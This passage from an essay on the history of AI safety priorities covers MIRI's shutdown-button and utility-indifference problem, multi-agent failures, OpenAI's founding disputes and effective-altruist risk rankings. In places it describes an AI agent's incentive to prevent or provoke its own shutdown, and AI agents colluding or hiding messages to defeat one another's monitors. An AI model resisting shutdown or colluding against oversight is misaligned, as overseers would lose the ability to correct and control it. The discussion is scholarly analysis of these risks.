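MIRI turned these ideas into a research programme, which it announced in December 2014 in *Our new technical research agenda overview*. In the agenda itself, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals people give it, how to specify good goals, and how to make sure the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes.

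Much of the agenda is about how to repair the textbook theory of rational agents so that it applies to real machines. Standard probability theory assumes a reasoner who sees every logical consequence of what it knows, but a real machine can't work out every consequence. Many formal models also treat an agent as separate from the world it acts on, when a real machine is part of that world.

One of its problems is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button but has no reason to cause or prevent the press. Suppose the chess robot's designers credit it with 1,000 wins if its owner unplugs it. It then expects 1,000 wins whether or not it is unplugged, so protecting the plug would only waste 20 games. If they set the credit at 1,100, it has a reason to provoke its owner into unplugging it. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2013 racing model, called his version of this idea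 utility indifference, and Soares and Fallenstein consider it a partial solution. One difficulty is that an indifferent robot has no reason to repair a broken switch, even if it would lose only one game by doing so.

Soares and Fallenstein also say they chose problems partly for their neglectedness, meaning that few people were already working on them. They left out methods for proving that software is correct, which they called crucial, mainly because an active community already studied them. They did not apply this criterion to power. They warned that giving people total control of a superintelligence would put "unprecedented power into the hands of a small few", but largely set such questions aside as philosophical, without arguing that political scientists already study tyranny.

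MIRI announced in *New paper* (2016) that it would spend about half of its research time on a second agenda, focused on machine learning. This agenda is about how to align AI systems with the interests of their operators, which a small group that wanted to rule would need to do.

### Two obedient machines

The shutdown example has one machine and one owner, and it assumes the owner should get their way. It leaves out the owner's competitors and everyone else the machine affects. Suppose instead that two chemical companies each have an AI that designs new products and obeys its owner perfectly. Each company can be careful and test every chemical for a year before selling it, or it can rush. The table gives their profits in billions of dollars, with company A's first.

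| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B tests, A earns 4 by rushing and 3 by testing. If B rushes, A earns 1 by rushing and nothing by testing. A's AI therefore correctly advises A to rush whatever B does, and B's AI gives B the same advice. Both companies rush and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by testing. Untested chemicals also get into the rivers, and the table leaves out the harm to people who drink the water.

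Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both AIs work exactly as their owners intend, and making them more obedient or better at arithmetic would not help. In the 2013 racing model, by contrast, the disaster happens because the winner's AI goes wrong.

If a government fined companies more than 1 for rushing, each would do better by testing, whatever the other did. Even without a government, the companies might both test if they expect to compete again, because each can threaten to rush forever if the other rushes once. If d is the chance of another round after each one, testing forever is worth 3/(1 − d), while rushing is worth 4 now and d/(1 − d) later. Testing is at least as good when d is one third or more.

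The threat doesn't work if one company can win outright by rushing, because there will be no next round. The payoffs in the table can also lead to power concentration. A company that earns 4 while its rival earns nothing can spend the money on a better AI, start the next round ahead, and eventually have no rival.

### Why only one machine?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern published their work on utility in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, a book mainly about situations with several players. They needed utilities to fill in tables like the one above. Rational-agent theory therefore gave AI safety the tools to study competition between agents as well as the behavior of a single machine.

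People in and around MIRI did use these tools. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the point that an AI in a conflict might give itself a taste for revenge and show this to its opponent, so that the opponent believes its threats. Soares and Fallenstein discuss an agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. They also report that Bárász and colleagues wrote programs that read each other's code and cooperate when they can prove the other will too. Such programs might help the two chemical companies avoid a race. But Soares and Fallenstein wanted to know how one agent should reason, and they say in a footnote that game theory "informs, but does not define" their research.

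Other assumptions reduced the number of players. In a fast takeoff, only one player matters. Russell's older model treated humanity as a single person, which removed conflicts between people. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) reports that people in informal discussions widely assumed a group of advanced AI agents would act as one. There was also a practical reason to focus on one person with one AI. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) notes that this case is simpler to think about, and that getting an AI to do what even one person wants was still hard in many areas.

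The most defensible reason for starting with a single AI is practical, since researchers in most subjects start with the simple case. That doesn't explain why AI safety researchers were slow to move on to other cases, but their expectation of a fast takeoff does.

The founders did not invent the rational agent, but they had some choice about whether to use it. Russell and Norvig's textbook describes other approaches to AI, including attempts to copy how people think, and Russell and Subramanian complained that perfect rationality is impossible to achieve. Yudkowsky rejected neural networks, so he could have rejected this theory too. Politics is a poor explanation for why he kept it. A theory of individual choice might appeal to libertarians, but left-wing economists use it too, and Russell and Norvig were writing for computer science students.

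### Do intelligent machines have to be agents?

Omohundro thought that powerful AIs of almost any design would eventually become rational agents. An AI that can change its own code will look for and remove inconsistencies in its preferences, because each one is a way to lose resources. Once it has removed them all, it will behave as if it maximises expected utility. AI safety researchers use the term "coherence theorems" for results, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, that connect consistent preferences with maximising expected utility.

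Drexler objects that a system can meet the conditions trivially. A machine meets them if it does nothing, values every outcome equally, or acts only once and so cannot act inconsistently. More knowledge would make a translation program better at translating without giving it any reason to prevent its own shutdown.

The example of the three cities has a related problem. The traveller who pays $30 to go in a circle may enjoy driving. If utilities can apply to whole journeys as well as to places, almost any behaviour maximises some utility function, so the theorem by itself predicts very little.

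Drexler therefore imagined a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which developers automate one task after another, including the tasks involved in building AI, until the services together can do anything a superintelligence could. No single service needs long-term goals. A group of services doesn't have to behave like one agent, because one can propose a plan, another can criticise it, and the client can consult either.

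The main reply is that the theorems matter for some machines. If a company trains a system to get results in the world over several months, its inconsistent choices will waste time and money it needs, and training will tend to remove them. Drexler accepts that people have argued persuasively that AI development could drift towards agents of this kind, but he doubts this would happen to most kinds of AI system.

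He was less convincing about demand. He wrote in a section heading that general-purpose AI agents "offer no compelling value". Hammond, Chan and colleagues expect the opposite in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, because systems that act on their own have a competitive advantage over systems that wait for people. Companies have since built such agents, although they sell them much as Drexler predicted, as services that customers start when they need them. After large language models arrived, Drexler returned to his model in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* and still presented general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services.

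His case helps test the inherited-theory explanation. Bell and Taillandier class him as a libertarian futurist, but he gave up the picture of a single general agent, and his list of dangers gives people a larger role. He warned that AI services could empower bad actors, disrupt society and addict their users, as well as help someone build a dangerous agent. We would expect this if theory had more influence than politics on which dangers people saw. But he is only one person, and by 2019 many others were also discussing misuse.

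### Many people and many machines

Critch and Krueger kept the idea that AI systems act for people but dropped the assumption that there is only one person and one system. In the simplest case, which they call single/single delegation, one person or organisation hands tasks to one AI system. In multi/multi delegation, many people or organisations rely on many systems. They found that most technical research on catastrophic risks from AI had been about the single/single case.

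They argue that a single/single world would not last. Outsiders would want a share in any very powerful system, and its creators might disagree about how to use it. The creators could also make money by selling copies of the system, and rival laboratories would try to reproduce its capabilities.

It is less clear whether researchers need to prepare for this in advance. On the optimistic view, people who can each control their own AI will work out the rest by negotiation. For example, countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which banned chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. On the pessimistic view, events may move too fast for negotiation. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, trading programs with competing owners caused one of the most dramatic falls in stock market history. Critch and Krueger don't predict which view will prove right,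 but they think it wise to work on the technical problems before the world becomes unstable.

One of their examples shows why nobody may be clearly to blame. Group A releases a system that is safe only because it lacks some ability. Group B publishes a program that supplies the missing ability, and A's system finds it. Neither piece was dangerous on its own, and Critch and Krueger compare the build-up of such pieces to pollution.

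The report's background dangers include development races, machines replacing people in the economy, and people depending on AI too much to look after themselves. These are structural risk and gradual disempowerment, yet the report is still about delegating tasks to AI. The number of agents therefore seems to have mattered more than the idea of agents. Even so, 12 of the report's 29 research directions are about the single/single case. Its subject is also human extinction, so it would not cover a dictatorship that kept people alive.

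By 2025 research on groups of AI agents had a much larger following. Hammond and colleagues number more than 40, including researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Jan Kulveit, who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. They describe three ways in which a group of agents can fail:

| Failure | When it happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal fail to work together | Two self-driving cars from different makers both wait, or both go |
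| Conflict | Agents with different goals fail to cooperate | The two chemical companies |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate where people want them to compete | Pricing programs keep prices high |

Hammond and colleagues say that aligning each AI with its owner won't prevent conflict if the owners want different things, which is also the lesson of the chemical companies. They think researchers have neglected such risks partly because groups of advanced agents are still rare, and partly because even one agent poses many unsolved problems. That neglect is consistent with the count by Delaney and colleagues, who found no papers on multi-agent safety from three leading companies.

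The remedies can work against each other. If the chemical companies' AIs can read each other's code and make binding deals, they can agree to raise prices as well as to test their products. *Colosseum* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents for collusion, cites studies of agents that divide markets between them or hide messages in ordinary text. Collusion also threatens some methods for controlling misaligned AI, because they use one system to watch another. Much multi-agent research is therefore still about misalignment, but in several systems rather than one.

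## OpenAI's founding and the fear of one group controlling AI

The people who founded OpenAI in 2015 wanted many people to control many AI systems, because they feared what would happen if one company had the only powerful one. They held this view while taking the possibility of superhuman machines seriously. In *Should AI Be Open?*, Scott Alexander (2015) noted with some dismay that many of those involved had read Bostrom and were deeply worried about AI.

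### A rival to Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX. Altman thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. The exchange is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages made public through a later lawsuit.

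Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory led by Demis Hassabis, in 2014. In February 2016 Musk wrote in an email that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Musk was a rival, and the emails contain no evidence that DeepMind had such a philosophy. Two months later he told a colleague that they had created OpenAI because no single company or person should control AI.

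Musk wrote these messages in private, so the fear was more than a slogan. It also helped OpenAI hire researchers, because it gave them a moral reason to avoid Google, whose DeepMind lab was competing for them. Three days before the launch, Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent.

The founders thought one remedy would help with both power concentration and misalignment, so they didn't exactly rank power concentration first. In a launch interview that Alexander quotes, the journalist Steven Levy asked whether giving AI away would empower a villain. Altman answered that many AI systems could contain the occasional bad actor, but nothing could counteract a single supreme system if a villain got hold of it or it went wrong by itself.

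The politics of OpenAI's founders and backers are harder to reconcile with the usual criticism of the founding circle. Peter Thiel, who had funded the Singularity Institute, also donated to OpenAI. The philosopher Patrick Lin, quoted by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2015), pointed out that some of OpenAI's backers were known for libertarian views and asked who would get to define a good outcome for humanity. Yet OpenAI (2015) announced itself in language a libertarian could like, calling for AI to extend "individual human wills" in "the spirit of liberty", and its founders were worried about a private company. People with libertarian sympathies can evidently still see private power as a danger, at least when others hold it.

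### Giving the technology away

To keep one group from controlling AI, OpenAI's founders made it a non-profit, with no shareholders to enrich, and committed to openness so that no one could keep the technology to themselves. OpenAI said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world.

The word "safely" in OpenAI's launch announcement anticipated the argument that followed. Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) reproduced the text on launch day, including its call for AI to be distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same wording a day later. OpenAI's page now reads "as possible", without "safely". Alexander's quotation, from less than a week after the launch, also lacks the word, so OpenAI may have removed it within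 days.

Alexander thought openness was dangerous. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes what he learns, Dr. Amoral can download it and skip the testing, so the most careless developer determines how fast AI advances.

He accepted that openness made sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, since the main problem would then be who controlled it. A fast takeoff would leave no time for everyone to get their own AI. If it produced obedient machines, a villain could use one, but that would be a reason to withhold the research from villains.

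Alexander was much less thorough about power. He expected governments to break up or regulate any company that became too strong, as they had threatened to do with Microsoft. He also considered a company that secretly outgrew the government, and wrote, "So Google takes over the world? Fine." He would have preferred constitutional government, but he thought losing it was far less bad than human extinction. This is the severity argument again, applied to a very mild tyranny in which Google's co-founder Larry Page rules a world of plenty. Alexander did not consider a government that used AI to escape its own constitution.

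Bostrom took power more seriously in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016; journal version 2017). He named two "paramount" problems. The control problem is how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, and the political problem is how to get the people who control them to serve the common good.

He thought that publishing code and methods would help with part of the political problem by making a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits. But it would also narrow the gap between competitors. If a developer needs six months to install controls after its AI is working, and its lead is shorter than that, stopping to do the work means losing the lead to someone less careful. Safety measures may also slow the AI, perhaps a hundredfold, and only a developer with a large lead could accept that and stay ahead.

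Openness can even help a small group to win. In Bostrom's simplest model, each researcher finds any given key idea at a rate r per year. Over y years, a group of n researchers has a probability q = 1 − e^(−rny) of finding it, and a probability q^k of finding all k ideas that an AI requires. Suppose that ry is 0.1 and that there are three ideas to find:

- If nobody shares anything, a group of 20 has a 65% chance of finding all three, and a lone researcher has less than 0.1%. The group is about 750 times as likely to succeed.
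- If everyone has published the first two ideas and only the last is missing, the group has an 86% chance and the lone researcher nearly 10%. The group is only nine times as likely to succeed.

If the last idea needed for advanced AI sets off a fast takeoff on ordinary computers, someone working in a garage could gain control of the future. But sharing AI research openly favours those who can already afford the hardware if progress depends on scarce machines.

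Bostrom also doubted that many AI systems would keep each other in check. He argued that competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human species that once shared the planet, and that systems built from the same published code might all have the same fault. He concluded that, for someone trying to minimise existential risk, a closer race was probably bad even for the political problem. A closer race made a singleton less likely, and he thought a world without one might be unable to stop somebody from releasing a cheap and devastating engineered organism, for example. Readers who don't share his hopes for a singleton have much less reason to accept his conclusion about the political problem.

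AI safety researchers did not all agree with Alexander and Bostrom. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported disagreement within the community and thought many people were "justifiably afraid" of putting the power to create advanced AI, and to determine its values, in too few hands. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard worried more about secret, large-scale projects. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, replied to Alexander that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing. If so, Dr. Amoral would need those computing resources as well as the download.

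There was hardly any dispute inside OpenAI. On 2 January 2016 someone whose name is redacted sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay and asked for his counter-arguments. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, answered that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI after it was built. He added that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing helped with recruitment for the time being, and Musk replied "Yup."

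The public message soon changed in the same way. When it had 60 researchers and engineers, OpenAI described its mission as building safe artificial general intelligence (AGI) and distributing its benefits as widely as possible. Sharing benefits protects less against concentrated power than sharing technology does, because whoever holds the technology can stop sharing the benefits. OpenAI now sells access to its most capable models and keeps the models themselves private.

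### More developers or fewer

Distributing AI widely reduces the chance that one group dominates, but it means more people could make a fatal mistake. Secrecy, licences and mergers reduce the number of people who could make that mistake by leaving control of AI with fewer people.

Suppose that every developer able to build a superhuman AI has a 5% chance of releasing one that kills everyone. The risk of extinction is 5% with one developer and about 40% with ten. Let c be the chance that a lone developer would use a working AI to rule everyone else, and assume that ten evenly matched developers would stop each other from doing so. If extinction and tyranny are equally bad, a single developer is safer as long as c is below about 37%. The threshold falls to about 9% if each developer's chance of a fatal mistake is only 1%.

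People who disagree about openness may therefore disagree only about how careless developers are and how far they would trust the winner. The calculation makes optimistic assumptions about both cases. Ten developers in a race would probably each take more risks than one developer alone, and they might not stay evenly matched. A developer with no rivals or outside scrutiny could also become careless.

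Some measures avoid the choice. Bostrom favoured openness about safety methods and a project's goals, which reveals little that would help a rival build a more powerful system. He thought outsiders could be especially useful on safety, because developers can fool themselves more easily about whether a system is safe than about how well it works. An outside body could also have the power to stop a lone developer, so the few people who held the technology would not have the final say.

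### From non-profit to company

In 2017 OpenAI's founders concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing. Sutskever estimated that somebody could build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. Donors were giving far less than that, and the founders agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company.

They then disagreed about who would control it. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk demanded a majority of the shares and the role of chief executive. In an email that September he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected this to change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 members. OpenAI published these emails while it was fighting Musk in court and had a motive to choose ones that embarrassed him, but his own words support much of its account.

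On 20 September 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told Musk that they couldn't accept the proposed structure. They wrote that OpenAI's aim was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's worry that Hassabis could create one, so they thought it was a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They said he had insisted on absolute control while saying that he didn't want it, but they did not accuse him of wanting to be a dictator. Musk replied within minutes that he had had enough. He later proposed that OpenAI join Tesla, left in February 2018, and founded a rival company, xAI, in 2023.

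In March 2019 OpenAI announced a company, governed by the non-profit, that capped investors' profits. In a 2022 message to Musk, Altman defended this arrangement as the only way OpenAI had found to raise enough money and still "give the AGI to humanity". The board could cancel all the shares if safety required it. In 2025 OpenAI replaced this company with a public benefit corporation, a business whose directors weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit.

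Musk sued in 2024, arguing that OpenAI had betrayed the purpose of his $38 million donation. The jury heard three weeks of testimony, deliberated for about two hours, and rejected his claims on 18 May 2026 (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). It found that he had sued too late and did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict (OPB, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*). Musk said he would appeal, according to The Free Press Journal.

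OpenAI did help prevent a Google monopoly, mostly by becoming a strong competitor. Ben Hoffman had objected to this in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, arguing that DeepMind was more dangerous with a credible rival than without a close one. Brockman, a founder who had warned of dictatorship four months earlier, also saw the problem. In January 2018 he used the severity argument with Musk, saying that OpenAI should not risk destroying the world in a close race because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies."

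### Noticing one's own power

Richard Ngo's *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) applied the worry about power to the AI safety community itself. Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, called the community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, whatever its motives. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, tries to shape the values of AI systems, and tries to keep some research and models from release. Every advocacy group does some of this, but Ngo thought AI safety did more because it judges actions by their consequences, feels unusual urgency, and focuses on elites with similar motives.

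He expected outsiders to resist and thought they had good reason to, since people who want power can always find a noble justification. He advised the community to inform the public, work on ways to prevent concentrated power, and care more about whether decision-makers are competent than about whether they already worry about AI.

Three responses to Ngo's post disputed his advice much more than his description. One reader replied that the community could get better at winning power struggles. Another thought that people who ignored AI risk were probably less competent, and Ngo answered that people who took it seriously often lacked other skills. A later reviewer accepted his facts but saw little value in the post, arguing that American politics would have polarised over AI however cooperative the community had been.

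In a harsher post, *What just happened?*, Ngo argued that safety researchers, himself included, had helped OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic to race while giving powerful people the benefit of the doubt. He wrote that he had joined OpenAI in large part for money, prestige and closeness to power, and that he had once voted down a critical post because he was scared of alienating the company. His account relies heavily on memory and hindsight, and he is guessing at other people's motives, but he had little to gain from admitting his own.

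In the OpenAI emails, Sutskever and Brockman similarly admitted that they had been "careless in our thinking about the implications of control", partly because it seemed arrogant to plan for success. They also said they hadn't pressed the issue because they expected their shares to be valuable. Two years earlier, Altman had proposed that five people govern the technology "for the good of the world": himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Where the right use wasn't obvious, "the 5 of us would decide". Musk agreed to all of it during the same months that he and Altman were worrying about Google.

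OpenAI's founders first feared that Google would control AI, then that Musk would, and only later and less clearly saw the same danger in their own position. This looks like a real pattern, though a handful of people who wanted to build AI are too few to show how common it is. Bostrom remarked in a footnote that most groups will regard themselves as exceptionally altruistic and careful about safety, whether or not they are. Yudkowsky is a partial exception, because in his 2004 proposal he treated his own programmers as people who might hijack the future, though he relied mainly on their consciences to prevent it.

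If the pattern is common, founders could have influenced AI safety's priorities without their politics mattering much. A socialist who expected to build the first superhuman AI would have the same reason as a libertarian to study how to control it and to put off asking who should control its makers.

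## How effective altruists ranked the risks

Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours did not plan to build a superhuman machine, so they had less reason than OpenAI's founders to put off asking who would control one. They also had an explicit method for choosing between problems and published much of their reasoning. If AI safety left the problem of concentrated power to governments and campaigners because enough people already worked on it, the two organizations' documents are a good place to look for evidence of that decision.

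### Scale, solvability and neglectedness

The method estimates how much good one more person would do on each problem. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, created it, and 80,000 Hours developed it further with staff at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* divides the estimate into three parts, which are then multiplied together:

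- Scale is how much better the world would be if people solved the problem.
- Solvability is the share of the problem they would solve by doubling the effort that goes into it.
- Neglectedness depends on how much effort the problem already gets. One more person adds 2% to a group of 50 but only 0.1% to a group of 1,000.

Extra work on a crowded problem usually achieves less because people take the best opportunities first. For example, vaccinating children saves lives very cheaply, but governments and large foundations already do a lot of it, so a new donor will probably have to choose something less effective.

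A common rule of thumb is that each doubling of effort produces about the same amount of progress. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, called this the "law of logarithmic returns". One of his examples is American drug research, where spending has grown exponentially while the number of approved drugs has risen at a roughly steady rate. Under this rule, going from 50 workers to 100 achieves as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so each newcomer to the small group adds 20 times as much progress as each newcomer to the large one.

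Neglect is only a good sign if people ignore a problem for bad reasons. Few scientists try to stop ageing itself, partly because many think it is very hard. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also argues that diminishing returns don't guarantee that neglected problems are better to work on. A crowded problem may have started with such good opportunities that those left are still better than any on a neglected problem.

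Scale is harder to estimate than neglectedness. 80,000 Hours compares very different problems using several yardsticks, including one it associates with Bostrom, the risk that civilisation ends. Its scoring table measures this as a reduction in the risk of extinction or an increase in the expected value of the future. The choice of measure matters a great deal for power concentration, because a permanent tyranny might kill hardly anyone and still destroy most of the future's value.

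### How the category changes the answer

Suppose misalignment matters four times as much as AI-driven power concentration, both are equally solvable, and each doubling of effort brings the same progress. The good the next person does is then proportional to the problem's importance divided by the number of people already working on it. If 1,000 people work on misalignment and 50 on AI-driven power concentration, the next person contributes 4/1,000, or 0.004, by joining the first group and 1/50, or 0.02, by joining the second, which is five times as much.

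If we keep the danger the same but count everyone who works on tyranny and inequality, say 100,000 people, the next person contributes 1/100,000, or 0.00001. That is 400 times less than the next person working on misalignment contributes.

The figures of 1,000 and 50 are close to 80,000 Hours' own estimates, and the others are invented.

| People counted on misalignment | People counted on power | Where the next person does more good | The same, with square-root returns |
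|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | Power, by 5 times | Power, by 1.1 times |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | Misalignment, by 400 times | Misalignment, by 40 times |
| 50 | 50 | Misalignment, by 4 times | Misalignment, by 4 times |

The last row counts only people who study each danger directly. If about 50 people study takeover by machines and another 50 study takeover by people, misalignment ranks higher only because the example assumes it is more important.

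The last column uses a different rule for diminishing returns. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that in young fields the number of first-rate contributors grew with the square root of the total number of contributors, not its logarithm. It isn't clear how well the number of first-rate contributors measures progress, but both of these fields are young. If the square-root rule holds, the next person's contribution is proportional to importance divided by the square root of the number of workers, and the advantage of working on power concentration almost disappears.

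The 400-fold figure is also misleading because it measures scale and neglectedness for different problems, which 80,000 Hours warns against. It counts everyone who works on tyranny and inequality, but includes only the harm from tyranny that AI might cause. If the example included all tyranny and inequality in both measures, they would need to matter 100 times as much as misalignment for the next person to do equal good on either problem. Few people who expect misaligned AI to kill everyone would think they matter that much, so the next person would probably still do more good working on misalignment, though less than 400 times as much.

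A more useful question is how much general work against tyranny also protects people from tyranny through AI. Judges who defend free elections and reporters who expose corruption surely help a little. In the example, the next person does equal good on either problem once the 50 specialists have the equivalent of 200 more colleagues. The 100,000 people doing this general work would provide that if each did 0.2% as much against AI-driven tyranny as a specialist. Nobody has measured this share, and a small change in the guess reverses the ranking.

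80,000 Hours counts only the people who work on a problem directly, and accounts for everyone else's help by lowering its estimate of solvability. This method is reasonable in principle, but counting specialists is much easier than judging how much of their work other people would have done anyway. 80,000 Hours also acknowledges that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, and that someone could define a problem to make it look as pressing as possible.

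A narrow category can still make sense. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* points out that many people try to prevent nuclear war, but very few work on how to grow food in the nuclear winter that might follow. Similarly, an election lawyer is unlikely to know how to check whether a military AI system is secretly loyal to the company that built it.

### What Open Philanthropy feared and what it funded

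Open Philanthropy came to AI safety partly through the people who founded the field. Staff at GiveWell, a charity evaluator closely connected with Open Philanthropy, had discussed AI with MIRI for years, partly because GiveWell's audience was interested in MIRI.

Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a brief investigation from 2015, spends most of its discussion of risks on Bostrom's fear of losing control of a machine. But it also considers governments and other organisations that might use AI as a weapon or for social control. Open Philanthropy thought these risks were "potentially as important" as loss of control, and noted that they had been analysed less and were not a major focus of MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute.

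Dario Amodei, an adviser who then worked at Baidu and later co-founded Anthropic, was especially worried about what might happen if one country expected another to automate its military strategy. He suggested this might be among the most serious and least studied risks of advanced AI, but also among the hardest to address.

In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, explained in the post *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* why AI would be a major priority that year. He listed misuse before accidents. He thought authoritarians, terrorists or other people seeking power could use AI to do almost limitless and perhaps permanent damage. He guessed that a catastrophic accident was not very likely, given the precautions people would take, but said he could easily change his mind.

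Neither document gives existing work by governments and civil society as a reason to set political power aside. The closest passage is about jobs and inequality, which Karnofsky expected to focus on less, partly because they were "somewhat less neglected" than misuse and accidents, and partly because he expected them to develop gradually and do less damage. He thought political misuse needed more attention and particularly wanted research on how to prevent it.

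But he was cautious about funding that research. He thought people with grants to discuss misuse would have an incentive to attract attention, which might lead to premature regulation. He also thought technical research on accidents could help with misuse indirectly. If accidents proved easy to prevent, people could turn to misuse, and if they proved hard to prevent, the technical research would be extremely valuable. This is a fair argument for some technical research, but it favours starting with accidents whatever the research finds.

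Daniel Dewey, the programme officer in charge of the grants, described the results a year later in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017). He had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and been a research associate at MIRI, so he knew the founding circle well. The piece begins with what he called strategic risks, because effective altruists had historically emphasised them less. These included arms races and a government or company using a lead in AI against most people's interests.

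Open Philanthropy's spending on misalignment was much better organised than its spending on strategic risks. Dewey reported large grants to Stuart Russell's group in Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio's in Montreal, funding for MIRI, and plans for PhD fellowships. On strategic risks, Open Philanthropy funded the Future of Humanity Institute and made a few experimental grants, but Dewey said "we're not really sure how to build this field". He gave no amounts.

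He attributed the difference to the supply of researchers. Machine learning departments already had professors and students with most of the skills that alignment research needed, so funders could put them to work fairly quickly with a grant. Strategy needed people who understood geopolitics, the history of technology and machine learning, and no academic discipline trained them in all three.

Open Philanthropy thought political misuse had received less analysis than loss of control, yet it found more to fund on loss of control. This counts against the simplest form of the neglectedness explanation. Open Philanthropy also thought the two dangers might be equally important, which counts somewhat against the severity explanation. Solvability, or at least how easily a funder could find people to pay, fits better.

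Still, political scientists were already studying coups in 2017, and lawyers were studying executive power. Open Philanthropy could have paid some of them to learn about AI, just as it paid machine learning professors to learn about alignment. It may have found this harder partly because of whom it knew. Karnofsky considered its connections with effective altruists and AI researchers an advantage, but he also listed the risk of an "echo chamber" as a reservation. The founding circle could therefore have influenced funding through its network, even if the decision-makers took political misuse seriously.

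### 80,000 Hours changes its ranking

80,000 Hours has ranked AI among its top problems since 2016, but it did not publish a profile of extreme power concentration until April 2025, according to its archive. That month it also decided to focus on helping people make the transition to advanced AI go safely. It updated the profile in October, and by 2026 it ranked extreme power concentration second, after power-seeking AI and ahead of engineered pandemics. Gradual disempowerment was further down the list.

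Defining the risk narrowly probably helped it rank higher. 80,000 Hours places AI-driven power concentration near the top of its list, but places stable totalitarianism in general below its top priorities. In her profile for 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar counts only the few dozen people who work on power concentration that AI could cause.

Her main argument is that large undertakings have always needed many people to cooperate. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. Leaders have to persuade their workers that the project is at least acceptable, but a leader with enough AI workers wouldn't need to. The first developer to automate AI research might also get far ahead of everyone else.

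Hadshar describes several ways this could turn into political power, and thinks they could reinforce each other. A small group might take over a government by force, which Hadshar has also studied in detail with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden. The group might also become so rich that governments could no longer restrain it. About half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour, and a company with a monopoly on AI workers could collect a large part of that. Biased AI advisers, like those in the Apex example, might keep most people from understanding what was happening until it was too late to resist.

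The economic route is demanding, because to outgrow the rest of the world, a country would probably need to start with more than half of world output, give up some of the gains from trade, and stop its technology from spreading. But if a small group did gain control, it would be very hard to remove. If machines did all the work and fighting, strikes would be ineffective and uprisings would be unlikely to succeed.

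Hadshar was more tentative about why this would be bad. In *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post introducing the profile, she said she was most persuaded by common sense and by her dislike of a universe with one dominant actor, which she called "very woolly". The profile gives more specific reasons, such as the atrocities that unchecked rulers have committed, but it doesn't quantify the danger's scale, so someone using the method would still have to guess how much more misalignment matters, if it matters more at all.

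### Objections and advice

One objection is that concentrated power could reduce other dangers. A single AI developer would have no competitors to race, and if one country held all the power, there could be no war between great powers. Fewer people would be able to use AI to make biological weapons.

That last point is also an objection to some of the remedies. Hadshar suggests sharing the most capable AI widely so that nobody has a large advantage, but this could give dangerous technology to people who want to kill as many others as possible. Her answer is to share capabilities widely when that is safe, and otherwise to share them with several trusted institutions, such as Congress and independent auditors. This requires someone who can tell beforehand which capabilities are safe, and whoever does that would also have considerable power.

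Hadshar also replies that regulation, international agreements and better technical safeguards could reduce these dangers without a dictator. In the meantime, the struggle for dominance might make powerful people more reckless. She thinks it is unclear whether power concentration would make the other risks from AI better or worse overall.

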